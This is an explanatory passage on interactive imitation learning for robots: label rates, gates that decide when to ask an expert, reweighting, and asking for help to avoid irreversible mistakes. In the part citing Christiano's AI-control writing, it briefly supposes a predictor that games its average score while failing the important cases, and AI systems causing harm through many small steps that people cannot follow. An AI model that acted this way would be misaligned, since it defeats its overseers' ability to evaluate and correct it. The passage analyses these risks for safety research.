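With the same number of labels, the bound would be much looser for a real network. The log B of 10 used above corresponds to about 22,000 policies. The add-on network of Xu and colleagues has about 2 MB of trainable weights, and counting every possible setting of those bits gives a log B of about 11 million. The robot would need about 7 billion labels to get the same bound of 1.6. Networks learn from far fewer labels in practice, so the formula is more useful for showing how the loss depends on u, H and N than for predicting how well a particular robot will do.

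Li and Zhang count the expert's effort but not the robot's time. Ten thousand runs of 1,000 steps take about 93 hours at 30 steps a second. That may be acceptable if the robot is doing useful work anyway, but less so if it spends much of the time failing.

### Is a random label worth more than a demonstrated one?

To compare STAGGER with behaviour cloning, Li and Zhang define C as the cost of one interactive label divided by the cost of one state in a demonstration. They expect C to be at least 1, because an expert performing a task for 1,000 steps supplies 1,000 labels in one continuous motion, while one labelling a random state must first understand it.

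With C = 1, 10,000 labels take as much effort as ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps. The bound for behaviour cloning is of the order of R log B divided by the number of demonstrations, where R is the largest total reward. Here that is 1,000 × 10 / 10 = 1,000, which equals R, so the bound guarantees nothing. This compares two worst-case limits, not the performance of two trained robots.

In general, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, which is 1,000 in the example. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u equals R and the advantage disappears.

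Li and Zhang tested both methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on four standard tasks that involve controlling a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a running "half-cheetah". Runs lasted up to 1,000 steps, the expert was a small trained network, and each result is an average over ten repetitions. STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. The gains were larger on the walker and half-cheetah than on the hopper and ant, which are easier tasks.

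Part of this gain may come from more varied training states rather than from interaction. In these tests, behaviour cloning received its labels in order along an expert run, so its first few hundred states were consecutive moments of the same motion, while each of STAGGER's labels came from a different run. Training behaviour cloning on states drawn at random from many expert runs would show how much of the gain comes from this variety and how much from visiting the policy's own states.

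For the same total number of labels, labelling every state of a run generally did worse than labelling one state per run. The difference was large on the ant and half-cheetah, where a poor early policy could keep moving uselessly until the end of the run while the expert labelled every state. On the hopper and walker, the two approaches performed more similarly because the simulator ended the run after a fall, which cut off many useless states. Li and Zhang suggest a compromise, such as labelling 50 random states per run, which gave comparable results in earlier work.

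### Starting from demonstrations

Robots rarely start learning from nothing, and a poor first policy may never reach the states in which labels would help. Li and Zhang therefore designed the variant WARM-STAGGER, which keeps only the policies that agree with all the available demonstrations, then has the expert label one randomly chosen decision per run. Its guarantee is roughly the better of those for learning from the demonstrations alone and learning from the sampled labels alone.

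They also constructed a task in which the combination is far better than either method alone. An agent walks along the edge of a cliff, and after any wrong step it falls and cannot return. Now and then the expert moves onto a safe slope and then returns. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, where an agent that does not know the way out stays until the end of the run.

The expert never visits the rest area, so demonstrations do not show how to leave it. STAGGER alone keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned the edge. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and needs only a few labels to learn the way out of the rest area. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, 3,200 demonstrated steps were enough for WARM-STAGGER to improve immediately. With only 200, it still had to learn the edge by falling.

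When both kinds of label cost the same, the combined method did better than STAGGER on the ant task and about as well on the other MuJoCo tasks. When an interactive label cost twice as much, the combined method beat both alternatives on all four tasks if the share of demonstrations was well chosen. The budgets were small. The easier tasks had 400 labels, less than half of one expert run, and the harder ones had 1,200. Spencer and colleagues found that behaviour cloning came close to the expert on most tasks of this kind when it had 25 full runs, so the advantage of random labels is best established for very scarce data.

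The theory also requires a finite set of actions and an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. The MuJoCo tasks have continuous actions, so the theory doesn't cover those experiments. Human experts violate the second condition. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that they also act on what they remember and may respond differently when a state recurs.

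### How long a rare failure can go unlabelled

All these guarantees concern averages. Suppose the expert labels 1% of decisions at random, and the policy fails in a state that comes up once in 10,000 decisions. The probability that a decision is both a failure and labelled is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, so the expert takes a million decisions on average to label the first failure. At 30 decisions a second, that is about nine hours, during which the robot fails about 100 times.

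| Label rate | Average wait for a labelled failure | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6 minutes | 1 |
| 10% | 56 minutes | 10 |
| 1% | 9.3 hours | 100 |
| 0.1% | 93 hours | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 386 days | 100,000 |

The wait for a labelled failure can be much longer than average. At the 1% labelling rate, there is a 37% chance that a million decisions pass without one and a 5% chance that three million do. Sixteen robots that share their labels would get their first labelled failure in about 35 minutes, but they would still fail about 100 times between them in that time.

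In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano points out that with 1% random labelling, a learner can make on average 99 bad decisions without feedback before one is labelled and counted as a mistake. A theorem that guarantees at most ten mistakes therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions. He considers this the main reason to label a substantial share of decisions, and also a reason to look for something better than purely random labelling, such as directing the expert to the decisions most likely to be surprising.

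Finding no failures in the sample gives limited reassurance for the same reason. If experts label 10,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 30 decisions a second, that rate would mean a failure about every two minutes.

An average error rate also gives every step equal weight, so it can be low even when the policy often errs in the steps that matter most. Suppose that in a run of 1,000 steps, the plug-inserting arm moves through open air for 950 and touches the socket for 50. If the policy errs in 0.5% of all steps, and all its errors happen during contact, it errs in 10% of the steps that determine whether the plug goes in.

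*Online guarantees and AI control* describes an extreme version of this problem. A predictor could first do much better than people on some trivial detail, then get every important prediction wrong, and its total score would still be as good as a human's. Christiano calls this behaviour very unnatural, but rare hard steps are enough to cause the problem in a robot that doesn't behave this way.

Predictions that are each reasonable can also add up to a harmful omission. In a reply to Christiano, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) imagined an important remark that a human would make at least once in 100 rounds. In any single round, the best guess is that the human will not make it, but leaving it out of all 100 would be a disaster. Similarly, if an expert tightens the grip in only one of 100 similar moments, a robot that always takes the most likely action could never tighten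 its grip. It would drop the part despite agreeing with 99% of the expert's labels.

### Similar frames, late labels and still images

The waiting times above assume that each failure lasts a single decision, but real failures usually last longer. A plug that jams for two seconds produces 60 bad frames in a row. If failing states still make up one in 10,000 decisions, such a jam begins about every 5.6 hours, and the chance that at least one of its frames gets a label is 45%. The average wait for a labelled failure rises to about 12 hours, but only two or three jams happen in that time.

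This is better than 100 separate failures, but the label will probably miss the decision that caused the jam, which is only one frame in 60. A label on a later frame shows how to free the plug, if that is still possible, but not how to avoid jamming it.

A sample is also less informative when its frames are similar. A thousand labelled frames from 20 runs on one morning may all show the same tray of sockets, and the estimated error rate then depends mostly on those 20 runs. STAGGER takes only one label per run, which avoids similar frames from the same run, but successive runs can still resemble each other.

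Late labels add to the damage, because the policy keeps making the same mistake until they arrive. In the example with single-decision failures, the robot fails about 11 times an hour, so an eight-hour delay leads to another 86 failures. Li and Zhang point out that labelling whole runs can delay the learner's feedback and raise the number of labels it needs by a factor of H. According to *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), if there is no limit on the delay, even an optimal predictor's average regret may never shrink to zero.

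Christiano sees late labelling as an advantage because a person can think for hours about a decision the machine made in seconds. That extra time helps much more with buying an asset than with steering a gripper. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) also notes that people find it hard to label movements in hindsight, and the students in Laskey and colleagues' study struggled even with video.

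A labeller who sees only a single random frame has even less information, because the frame does not show whether the arm is speeding up or slowing down, or whether the plug has just slipped. Showing the preceding few seconds would help, but the labeller still could not feel the contact. No experiment described here has tested people who label isolated, randomly chosen moments of a real robot's work. The expert in Li and Zhang's tests was a network that returned its exact action for any state.

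Wrong labels interfere most with detecting rare failures. If 5% of the expert's labels are wrong and the policy fails in 0.01% of decisions, the sample contains about 500 wrong labels for every real failure. The engineers would have trouble finding a real failure even if it were in the sample.

A later policy can supply some of the missing labels. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) describes SeRA, a method in which policies trained with human corrections relabel recordings of the robot's earlier autonomous work. SeRA adds the labels it accepts to the human corrections and needs no reward signal. Relabelling can apply what the corrections taught to many more states. But if nobody has corrected a failure, the later policy may well repeat it when relabelling the recording.

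### When average performance is enough

Christiano later argued in *Low stakes alignment* (2021) that continuous retraining suffices when stakes are low. Stakes are low if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. When conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but it learns from the new data and the total harm stays small. The argument fails if a few decisions can do great harm, because retraining would come too late to prevent it.

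The formal version uses two quantities. The largest difference that one decision can make, if the system acts well from then on, is ρ, which corresponds closely to the recovery cost u in imitation learning. The delay k is the number of decisions between an action and the first one for which the system has trained on its result. Over T decisions, the goal is a total loss of at most the order of

ρ · k · √T

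This is a useful limit only if ρk, the damage the system can do before it retrains, is small compared with everything at stake.

Suppose each plug counts as one decision, the arm inserts 800 plugs a day, and the worst it can do is break a €2 socket. If it retrains every night, k is about 800 and ρk is €1,600. If it retrains after every five plugs, ρk is €10. Ignoring constant factors, the bound falls below the cost of breaking every socket when T exceeds k². That takes 25 plugs if the arm retrains after every five, and 640,000 plugs, or 800 working days, if it retrains nightly.

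Faster updates reduce k but not ρ. If the arm can also wreck a €20,000 machine with one movement, ρk is €100,000 even with the short cycle. The calculation assumes feedback on every plug. If the expert labels only 1% of them, the arm breaks about 100 sockets in the same way before it gets the first relevant label, however fast it retrains.

The √T rate is proven for convex losses, where gradual training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but offers only an informal argument, and is prepared to change this view if experiments contradict it. Xu and colleagues' book-flipping add-on failed every trial after repeated corrections and updates, which is at least a reason for caution.

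A system can be unsafe even when each of its decisions has low stakes. Christiano describes a world in which every large change takes thousands of small steps, and AI systems still do great damage because people cannot tell what any one step is for. For example, a robot could wear down a joint slightly with every movement. If no single image shows the wear, the labeller will approve every sampled decision, and a higher label rate will not help.

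Some events are unacceptable even once, such as a car hitting a pedestrian at high speed in a residential street. Christiano calls such events "catastrophes" in *Learning with catastrophes*. A label that arrives after the action cannot prevent the first catastrophe, so a robot that could cause one needs a safeguard that works before it acts.

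## How does choosing when to ask the expert change the training data?

Using a gate to request expert labels at difficult moments can make each label more useful than random sampling does, but the labelled states no longer represent the robot's ordinary work. Mistakes that the gate does not detect can almost disappear from the training data.

Let P(s) be how often the robot meets state s, and g(s) the probability that the gate asks for a label there. The share of s among the labelled states is then

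P(s | labelled) = g(s) · P(s) / G

where G is the sum of g(s) · P(s) over all states, which equals the overall label rate. With random labelling, g(s) is the same everywhere and cancels out. With any other gate, the training data contains more of the states in which the gate often asks and less of the rest.

Suppose 95% of the plug-inserting arm's decisions are routine. In another 4%, something is hard in a way that the gate recognises, such as a bent pin. In the remaining 1%, the policy is wrong but the gate detects nothing unusual. Call these confident mistakes. Over 100,000 decisions, or just under an hour of work, the labels come out as follows:

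| Kind of decision | Decisions | Gate's chance of asking | Labels from the gate | Labels from random sampling at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95,000 | 1% | 950 | 4,332 |
| Recognised as hard | 4,000 | 90% | 3,600 | 182 |
| Confident mistakes | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 46 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4.56% | 4,560 | 4,560 |

The gate supplies about 20 times as many labels for the hard states as random sampling would, but confident mistakes make up only 0.2% of its labels, compared with 1% under random sampling. The gate is the better choice if most of the policy's mistakes happen in states where it is uncertain. Random sampling is better if confident mistakes cause most of the harm.

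Takeovers change the sample further. Once a person steers, the robot visits states that the person's actions lead to, so P(s) depends on both the person and the policy. Keeping only the corrections from successful runs also changes the sample. If operators can rescue half of the worst failures, this filter discards the labels from the other half.

### Reweighting the labels

If engineers know g(s), the gate's probability of asking in state s, they can correct the imbalance by weighting each label by 1/g(s). State s then contributes g(s) · P(s) · 1/g(s) = P(s) on average, as it would under random sampling. In the example, each label on a confident mistake counts 100 times and each label on a hard state about 1.1 times.

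The corrected figures are right on average but noisy. The number of confident mistakes that get labelled averages 10 but typically varies by about 3, so an estimate of how common they are is off by about 30%. Random sampling would label about 46 of them, which would reduce the error to about 14%. By a standard approximation, the 4,560 weighted labels measure average performance about as precisely as 1,040 random ones. In training, one wrong label with a weight of 100 can do considerable harm. Capping the weights limits this harm but brings back some of the imbalance.

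Reweighting fails where g(s) is zero, because there are no labels to weight. This normally happens with a fixed threshold, where the robot never asks below the threshold. Designers can avoid this by giving the robot a small chance of asking in every state, such as the 1% in the example. Without that 1%, the confident mistakes would have no labels.

Full reweighting also removes the extra emphasis on hard states that the designers chose a gate to get. The weights are therefore most useful for measuring how often the policy errs. A large network that can fit all the labelled states may lose little by training on an uneven sample, but an unweighted error rate from that sample is wrong.

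### Gates that measure the policy's doubt

Many gates ask when the policy is unsure of its action. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, measured this with several networks trained for the same task, ten of them in a pendulum experiment. At every step:

1. Each network proposes an action.
2. The software computes the variance of the proposals, which Menda and colleagues call doubt.
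3. If the doubt is above a threshold, the expert acts.
4. Otherwise the software compares the average proposal with the expert's action, and the policy acts only if the two are close enough.

Suppose four networks output moves for the plug of 2 mm left, 1 mm left, 1 mm right and 2 mm right. The variance is 2.5 mm², and the robot asks for help. If all four output 2 mm right, the variance is zero and the robot doesn't ask, even if the expert would move left.

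The method assumes that experts stay away from danger. If they do, the training data contains few states close to failure, and the networks tend to disagree on states for which they have little data. In the original design, the expert labelled every state and the gate determined only who acted. Later systems involve a person only when the gate fires, so the gate also determines which states get labels.

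Doubt doesn't reliably show when the robot needs help in states that are familiar but leave little room for error, such as when it moves a spoon close to someone's mouth. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore also measures risk. A separate network estimates the policy's chance of completing the task from the current state, giving later success less weight, and risk is one minus that estimate. The robot asks the expert for help when either doubt or risk is above its threshold.

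The supervisor sets these thresholds by choosing a target rate of requests, for example 1% of time steps. The software then places each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far lie above it. Because doubt and risk can be high in different states, the robot would have asked for help in 1% to 2% of those states. The actual rate can drift afterwards, since each update changes the policy and the states it visits.

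*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows that a policy whose uncertainty is measured by variance can fail to request help when it needs it and request help when it doesn't. In a driving simulator, the car in front of a novice policy suddenly turned right. A human expert thought the policy needed help, but the variance stayed below the threshold for a request, and a safety violation followed. Later, a more proficient policy was handling a curve well when the variance triggered a request. These two examples don't establish how often either error happens.

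Cai and colleagues' gate learns from earlier corrections. When the person's action in a corrected state differs enough from the policy's, a network learns to output −1 for the person's action and +1 for the policy's. Training also spreads these values to the states that led there, and the robot asks for help when the output for its next action is high. It can therefore ask even in a familiar state if the policy keeps choosing the wrong action. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. But the network learns to recognise mistakes from states that a person has already corrected, so it may miss a new kind of mistake.

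### Gates that watch the task

A gate can also ignore the policy's doubt and check whether the task is moving forward. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) do this with a reward model, a large pretrained network that estimates from camera images and a written instruction how much of a task is complete. The estimate runs from 0 to 1, and the gate works as follows:

1. It looks for a sudden loss of progress in the last 75 estimates. It fires if they fall almost steadily and the latest is at least 0.05 below the highest.
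2. It looks for a stall in the last 225 estimates. It fires if they show no upward trend.
3. When either test fires, a person takes over and controls the robot until the end of the episode.

Both tests use rank correlation, which is 1 if every estimate is higher than the one before and −1 if every estimate is lower. The first test requires a value below −0.9 and the second a value below 0.

This gate can catch a confident mistake, because a dropped plug reduces progress even when the policy's networks agree closely. It will probably miss mistakes that don't slow the task down, such as pushing the plug in too hard. It also reacts late. Li and colleagues say the robot can repeat failed grasps for several seconds before it asks the expert. The corrections therefore mostly teach the policy how to recover from mistakes.

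They tested the gate on four real tasks with the same settings throughout. Diff-DAgger, one of the methods they compared it with, measures doubt inside a single diffusion policy. Each figure is the success rate in 20 unassisted runs, and the last three columns show results after two rounds of corrections:

| Task | Before corrections | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
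| Stacking two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Putting a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Moving bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Taking two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Reward-DAgger's policies succeeded in 51 of 80 runs, Diff-DAgger's in 44 and ThriftyDAgger's in 42. These differences could be due to chance. A clearer practical advantage is that Reward-DAgger's gate needs no recalibration when the policy changes. Li and colleagues observed that the two doubt-based gates often interrupted runs that were going well, so the expert spent time on routine states.

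Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, compare the policy's plan with recordings of successful work. Their system stores each moment of the training runs as a set of image features together with the 40 actions that followed. Then, five times a second:

1. The software finds stored moments that look like the current camera views.
2. It compares the actions that the policy plans with those that followed the stored moments.
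3. If the views or the actions match too poorly in two consecutive checks, the operator takes over.
4. While the operator works, the policy keeps planning in the background. It regains control when two consecutive plans pass a separate set of thresholds.

The thresholds come from six successful demonstrations that the policy never trained on. Each takeover threshold is set so that 5% of the checks on those demonstrations would fail it, compared with 30% for the return.

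In one of their tests, they moved a box 5 cm as the robot was about to open its lid, to provoke confident mistakes. The full gate called the operator in all ten runs. A version that checked only the planned actions never did, because the policy kept planning movements that resembled successful ones. The full gate also raised no false alarms in ten undisturbed runs.

Tang and Zhi then compared several ways of adding data to 30 demonstrations per task. The table shows averages over seven two-armed tasks:

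| Added data | Success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | none |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Corrections, with a person deciding when to switch | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Corrections, with AutoIntervene deciding | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

With 25 test runs per task, the last two rows represent 140 and 120 successes out of 175, a larger gap than chance in the test runs would usually produce. But each policy's corrections came from only ten successful rollouts per task, and another set of rollouts might change the order. Tang and Zhi suggest that people hand back control too late, which fills the corrections with states that the policy already handles, but they did not test this explanation separately.

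### When a person decides

When a person supervises the robot, the chance that a state gets labelled depends on what the person notices. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. People controlled the robot for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 time steps recorded. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy that could rate any state or action.

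By these ratings, the policy's actions were about as good in states where people intervened as in states where they did not. The difference lay in the preceding steps, where progress had stalled or reversed. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model the human gate as

g = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and g = β otherwise

Here V is the rated value of a state, δ is the least progress the person expects over k steps, α is the chance that they intervene when there is a stall, and β is the chance that they intervene otherwise. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order with simulated supervisors that followed this rule as with real people.

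By this account, human intervention works much like Reward-DAgger's gate. People give few labels for bad actions that don't delay the task, and they usually step in late. The chance of a label also depends on recent history, so the same state may get a label in one run but not in another. Engineers would have to estimate that chance before they could reweight human corrections.

The corrections were also imperfect and, by the same ratings, worse than human demonstrations of the task. The participants supervised policies that were still learning by trial and error, so people who watch a more capable robot may behave differently.

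### What does silence mean?

Most of the time, the expert watches without stepping in. Expert Intervention Learning, a method from Spencer and colleagues, uses these stretches as evidence that the policy's actions are good enough. When the expert does step in, the method treats the state as bad and the correction as a nearly optimal way back. It turns both kinds of evidence into constraints on a learned estimate of how good each action is, and the policy is then trained to stay in states where the expert would not intervene.

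Treating the expert's silence as approval makes sense only if the expert would have noticed a mistake. Suppose that 1% of the policy's decisions are wrong, and that an attentive supervisor steps in on 90% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the good ones. Only about 0.1% of the decisions the supervisor lets pass are wrong. If the same person watches several robots and catches just 20% of mistakes, that figure rises to 0.8%, close to the original 1%, so silence is almost no evidence that a decision was right.

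When the robot decides whether to ask, the lack of a correction is even weaker evidence that the expert approved, because the expert may not have been watching. In the example at the start of this section, 95,440 decisions receive no label, and 990 of them are confident mistakes. Confident mistakes therefore make up 1.04% of the unlabelled decisions, slightly more than their share of all decisions. A system that treated the unlabelled decisions as approved would train the policy to repeat these mistakes.

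### When the expert's habits change

A policy can also become wrong because the expert starts doing the task differently. If the operators start tilting each plug slightly before inserting it, networks trained on the old demonstrations will still predict similar actions, so a doubt-based gate will not call the expert.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, address this by adjusting the gate with every label that arrives. Their method, ConformalDAgger, draws an interval around each predicted action and asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. After a label, the width q changes to

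q + (γ / p) · (miss − α)

where miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The target miss rate is α, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability that this decision would get a label. Without a label, q stays the same.

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.1 mm and p = 0.2, a miss widens the interval by 0.45 mm and a hit narrows it by 0.05 mm. The width therefore holds steady when one label in ten is a miss. If the expert's habits change, misses become more common, the interval widens and the robot asks more often.

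Dividing by p is the same correction as weighting labels by 1/g(s), and it has the same drawbacks. When Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on share prices with 10% of the labels visible, dividing by p produced much wider intervals at large step sizes. They prove that the miss rate approaches its target in the long run, but the bound grows as p shrinks and is useless if p can be zero. In the main robot experiments, every decision had at least a 20% chance of being labelled, which is a lot of labelling for a robot in daily use.

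In simulation, the expert began placing a cup at a new location partway through training. Under ConformalDAgger, expert intervention immediately rose from about 20% to about 60% of each episode, while under EnsembleDAgger it stayed near 30%. The policies retrained with ConformalDAgger then adapted to the new location more quickly. When the robot's starting position changed instead, the two methods did about equally well.

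The team also tried the method on a real arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard, with an expert who switched from straight to zigzag strokes. The arm queried the expert more than it did when the expert's strokes stayed the same, and its retrained policy zigzagged more distinctly than EnsembleDAgger's. The team compared the two policies visually and reported no success rate.

These systems also trained on only the most recent data, up to 300 examples in simulation and 6,000 on the real arm. Discarding older data removes labels that reflect the old habit, but it also makes catastrophic forgetting more likely.

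### How few questions are enough?

Selective sampling is the theory of learners that choose which labels to request. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, analyse a rule that uses the margin, which is the probability of the most likely action minus that of the runner-up:

1. Keep every model of the expert that fits the labels so far well enough.
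2. In a new state, find how far the predictions of those models can differ from the current model's.
3. Ask if the difference is large enough, relative to the current model's margin, that another action could be the right one.

The robot acts without asking only when every model that still fits the data favours the same action. With high probability, the true model of the expert is among them, so the robot chooses the expert's most likely action. In theory, this rule prevents confident mistakes, but only if one of the available models describes the expert exactly and the software searches every model that still fits. An ensemble of ten networks is a tiny sample of those models, so all ten can agree on the wrong action.

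Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the rule guarantees

regret ≤ ε · T_ε + R / ε

queries ≤ T_ε + R · E / ε²

- Regret is the number of extra disagreements with the expert's labels, compared with always choosing the expert's most likely action.
- T_ε is the number of decisions in which the expert's own margin is at most ε. The bounds hold for whichever ε makes them smallest.
- R is the regret of the method that fits the models, roughly the logarithm of the number of models.
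- E, the eluder dimension, is roughly the longest series of states in which each could still bring a surprise after all the earlier ones.

The margin condition requires that the expert is never close to undecided. An expert who moves left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time has a margin of 0.4. If that is the smallest margin, and R = 10 and E = 20, the formulas give a regret of 25 and 1,250 queries, however long the robot works. If the smallest margin is 0.1, as with a 55:45 preference, the regret rises to 100 and the number of queries to 20,000.

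Close calls therefore require many labels. If 1% of ten million decisions have a margin of 0.1 or less, the query bound rises by 100,000. The regret bound rises by only 10,000, because a wrong choice between two nearly equal options adds little regret.

In imitation learning, small margins weaken the bound only if they occur in states that an expert who always takes the most likely action would reach. If that expert would never jam a plug, uncertainty about how to free a jammed one does not weaken the bound. But even with clear margins, the number of queries can be large. Sekhari and colleagues construct a problem with T decisions in which any learner that makes fewer than √T queries has regret of at least √T in some cases. Their imitation experiments covered only simulated pole balancing, and their theory assumes a finite set of actions.

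### Few experts and many robots

When several robots share an operator, a robot may ask for help and get no answer. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to assign people to robots. At each time step, the software gives every robot a priority score, and anyone free goes to the robot with the highest score. A person who starts helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if someone is available.

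Their own scoring rule gives priority to robots that cannot continue, then to those with high policy uncertainty, then to those at high risk of failure. In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, it achieved up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of human effort as the alternatives, which included random assignment. With four real arms and two people, the advantage was small, partly because people chose freely between equally good ways to push a block, which raised the policy's measured uncertainty even when it did not need help.

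Sharing supervisors also changes the training data, because a state's chance of being labelled then depends on what the other robots are doing. A moderately difficult state may get a label on a quiet morning but not during a busy hour. Resetting a stuck robot produces no labels, so the scoring rule leaves stuck robots idle for an initial period to free supervisors for corrections.

The Fleet-DAgger study assumes that people can switch between robots instantly. ThriftyDAgger's measure of the supervisor's burden includes the delay:

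B = C · (L + I)

The time that takeovers use is C × (L + I), where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the average length of a takeover. If L is 60 time steps, ten takeovers of 30 steps use 900 steps, while three takeovers of 100 steps use 480, and both produce 300 steps of correction data. A gate that triggers many short takeovers therefore uses more time for the same amount of data. It also helps to require more evidence before returning control to the robot than before letting it keep control, as ThriftyDAgger does with a stricter risk threshold for the return. When Tang and Zhi tested an older gate with a single threshold for both directions, control sometimes went back to the operator immediately after returning to the robot.

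*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for human help by giving the robot a second policy for repairing failures. A vision-language model monitors the camera images. When the task stalls and something is out of place, the model selects a repair, such as standing a fallen tile upright, and then checks whether the main policy can continue. If no learned repair works, a person demonstrates one, which is added to the repair policy's training data.

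The team ran four stations at once in a 14-minute session. The main policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people controlled the robots for 11% of the combined station time. That is about six minutes, so a single operator would have been busy for about 44% of the session. If each station needed help 11% of the time independently of the others, two or more would need it at the same time about 6% of the time. With 16 stations, this would happen more than half the time.

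### Why a falling intervention rate is not proof of a better policy

In an earlier Recova experiment, the robot learned to draw a mahjong tile from a wall of tiles. People took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. This drop is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but zero out of seven is still compatible with a true takeover rate of up to about 35%.

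How Liu and colleagues count episodes also affects the figures. After two interventions in a row, the next attempt is a full human demonstration, which counts as another episode with human control. This can raise the intervention rate while the policy is weak. When the repair policy succeeds, the episode ends without a human takeover, so the main policy can fail without adding to the rate. The count also leaves out episodes that the operator discarded.

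The intervention rate depends on both the states the robot meets and the gate. In the example at the start of this section, halving the chance of asking in hard states would reduce the label rate from 4.56% to 2.76% with no change in the policy. The chance of asking can fall in this way if an ensemble's networks come to agree on the same mistakes, or if a human supervisor grows tired, trusts the robot more or watches more robots. The rate also falls when the robot's work gets easier. A rise can be a good sign, as when ConformalDAgger queried the expert more often after the expert's habits changed.

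Tests without assistance give more direct evidence. Over 20 trials for each of Recova's four real tasks, average success rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after the main policy trained on the collected data, and to 87.5% with the repair policy switched on. On the tile-drawing task, the main policy improved from 25% to 85%. During deployment, engineers can make a similar check by collecting a small random sample of labels, whether or not the gate fires.

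## Can asking for help prevent irreversible mistakes?

In theory, asking for help can prevent irreversible mistakes, as long as the robot recognises when it needs help and the expert answers before the robot acts. Researchers have proved this in two ways, one based on comparing models of the expert and the other on measuring how familiar a situation is. Neither proof gives a limit tight enough to certify a real robot.

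### Why averages are not enough

Suppose the plug-inserting arm crushes its own gripper in the first of 1,000 decisions. After that, the policy and the expert both choose to keep still, which is the right action. The policy disagrees with the expert in only 0.1% of the states it visits, but it inserts no plugs. This is consistent with DAgger's bound, because the recovery cost u, the loss that one mistake can cause, is now the whole task.

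*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to a single choice. One action leads to "Heaven", where every later step earns a high reward, and the other to "Hell", where every later step earns a low one. A learner without help has to try one to find out which is which, and it cannot go back.

Most learning theory avoids this problem by resetting the learner after each run or by assuming it can always recover. Some definitions of regret don't capture the problem, because they compare the learner with the expert only in states the learner reaches. All actions are equally bad in Hell, so a learner that ends up there incurs no further regret. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with an expert run separately from the same starting state. If the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, a learner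 that chooses wrongly has a regret of T − 1 after T steps.

Unlike in low-stakes work, retraining soon after a mistake is no remedy here, so the learner needs the expert's answer before it acts.

### Acting only where plausible models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop the assumption of restarts. They compare a driver that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only a single car. Their imitator starts with a list of models of the expert. Each model gives the probability of every action the expert might take next, based on everything that has happened so far, and has a weight that reflects how plausible it is. At each step:

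1. The imitator ranks the models by weight.
2. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives. The robot takes the action on its own with that probability.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the robot asks the expert and does what the expert chooses.
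5. After an answer, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to the expert's choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the robot acted alone, the weights stay the same.

Suppose the arm can move left or right, and the imitator keeps two models. One gives left a probability of 0.7 and right a probability of 0.3, and the other gives 0.5 to each. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right. The robot therefore moves left on its own with probability 0.5, moves right on its own with probability 0.3, and asks the expert with the remaining probability of 0.2.

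If the two models start with equal weights and the expert chooses left, the weights become 0.58 and 0.42. One answer changes the weights little when the models nearly agree. But if a model gave the expert's choice a probability of zero, its weight drops to zero permanently.

The parameter α sets how implausible a model must be before the imitator ignores it. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, an α of 0.1 keeps only the top two models. An α of 0.01 keeps all four, so the robot is more cautious and asks for help more often. Ignored models stay on the list and can return if later answers raise their weights.

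Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary travel agency, in which the expert chose restaurants for three demanding clients. Each choice consisted of four yes-or-no answers, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the expert. A client would quit if the choices fitted some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own.

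Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. About three steps in eight involved a client, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of client requests. The rule can therefore avoid losing clients while rarely asking for help, when the list of models is small and includes the true one.

### What the theorems guarantee

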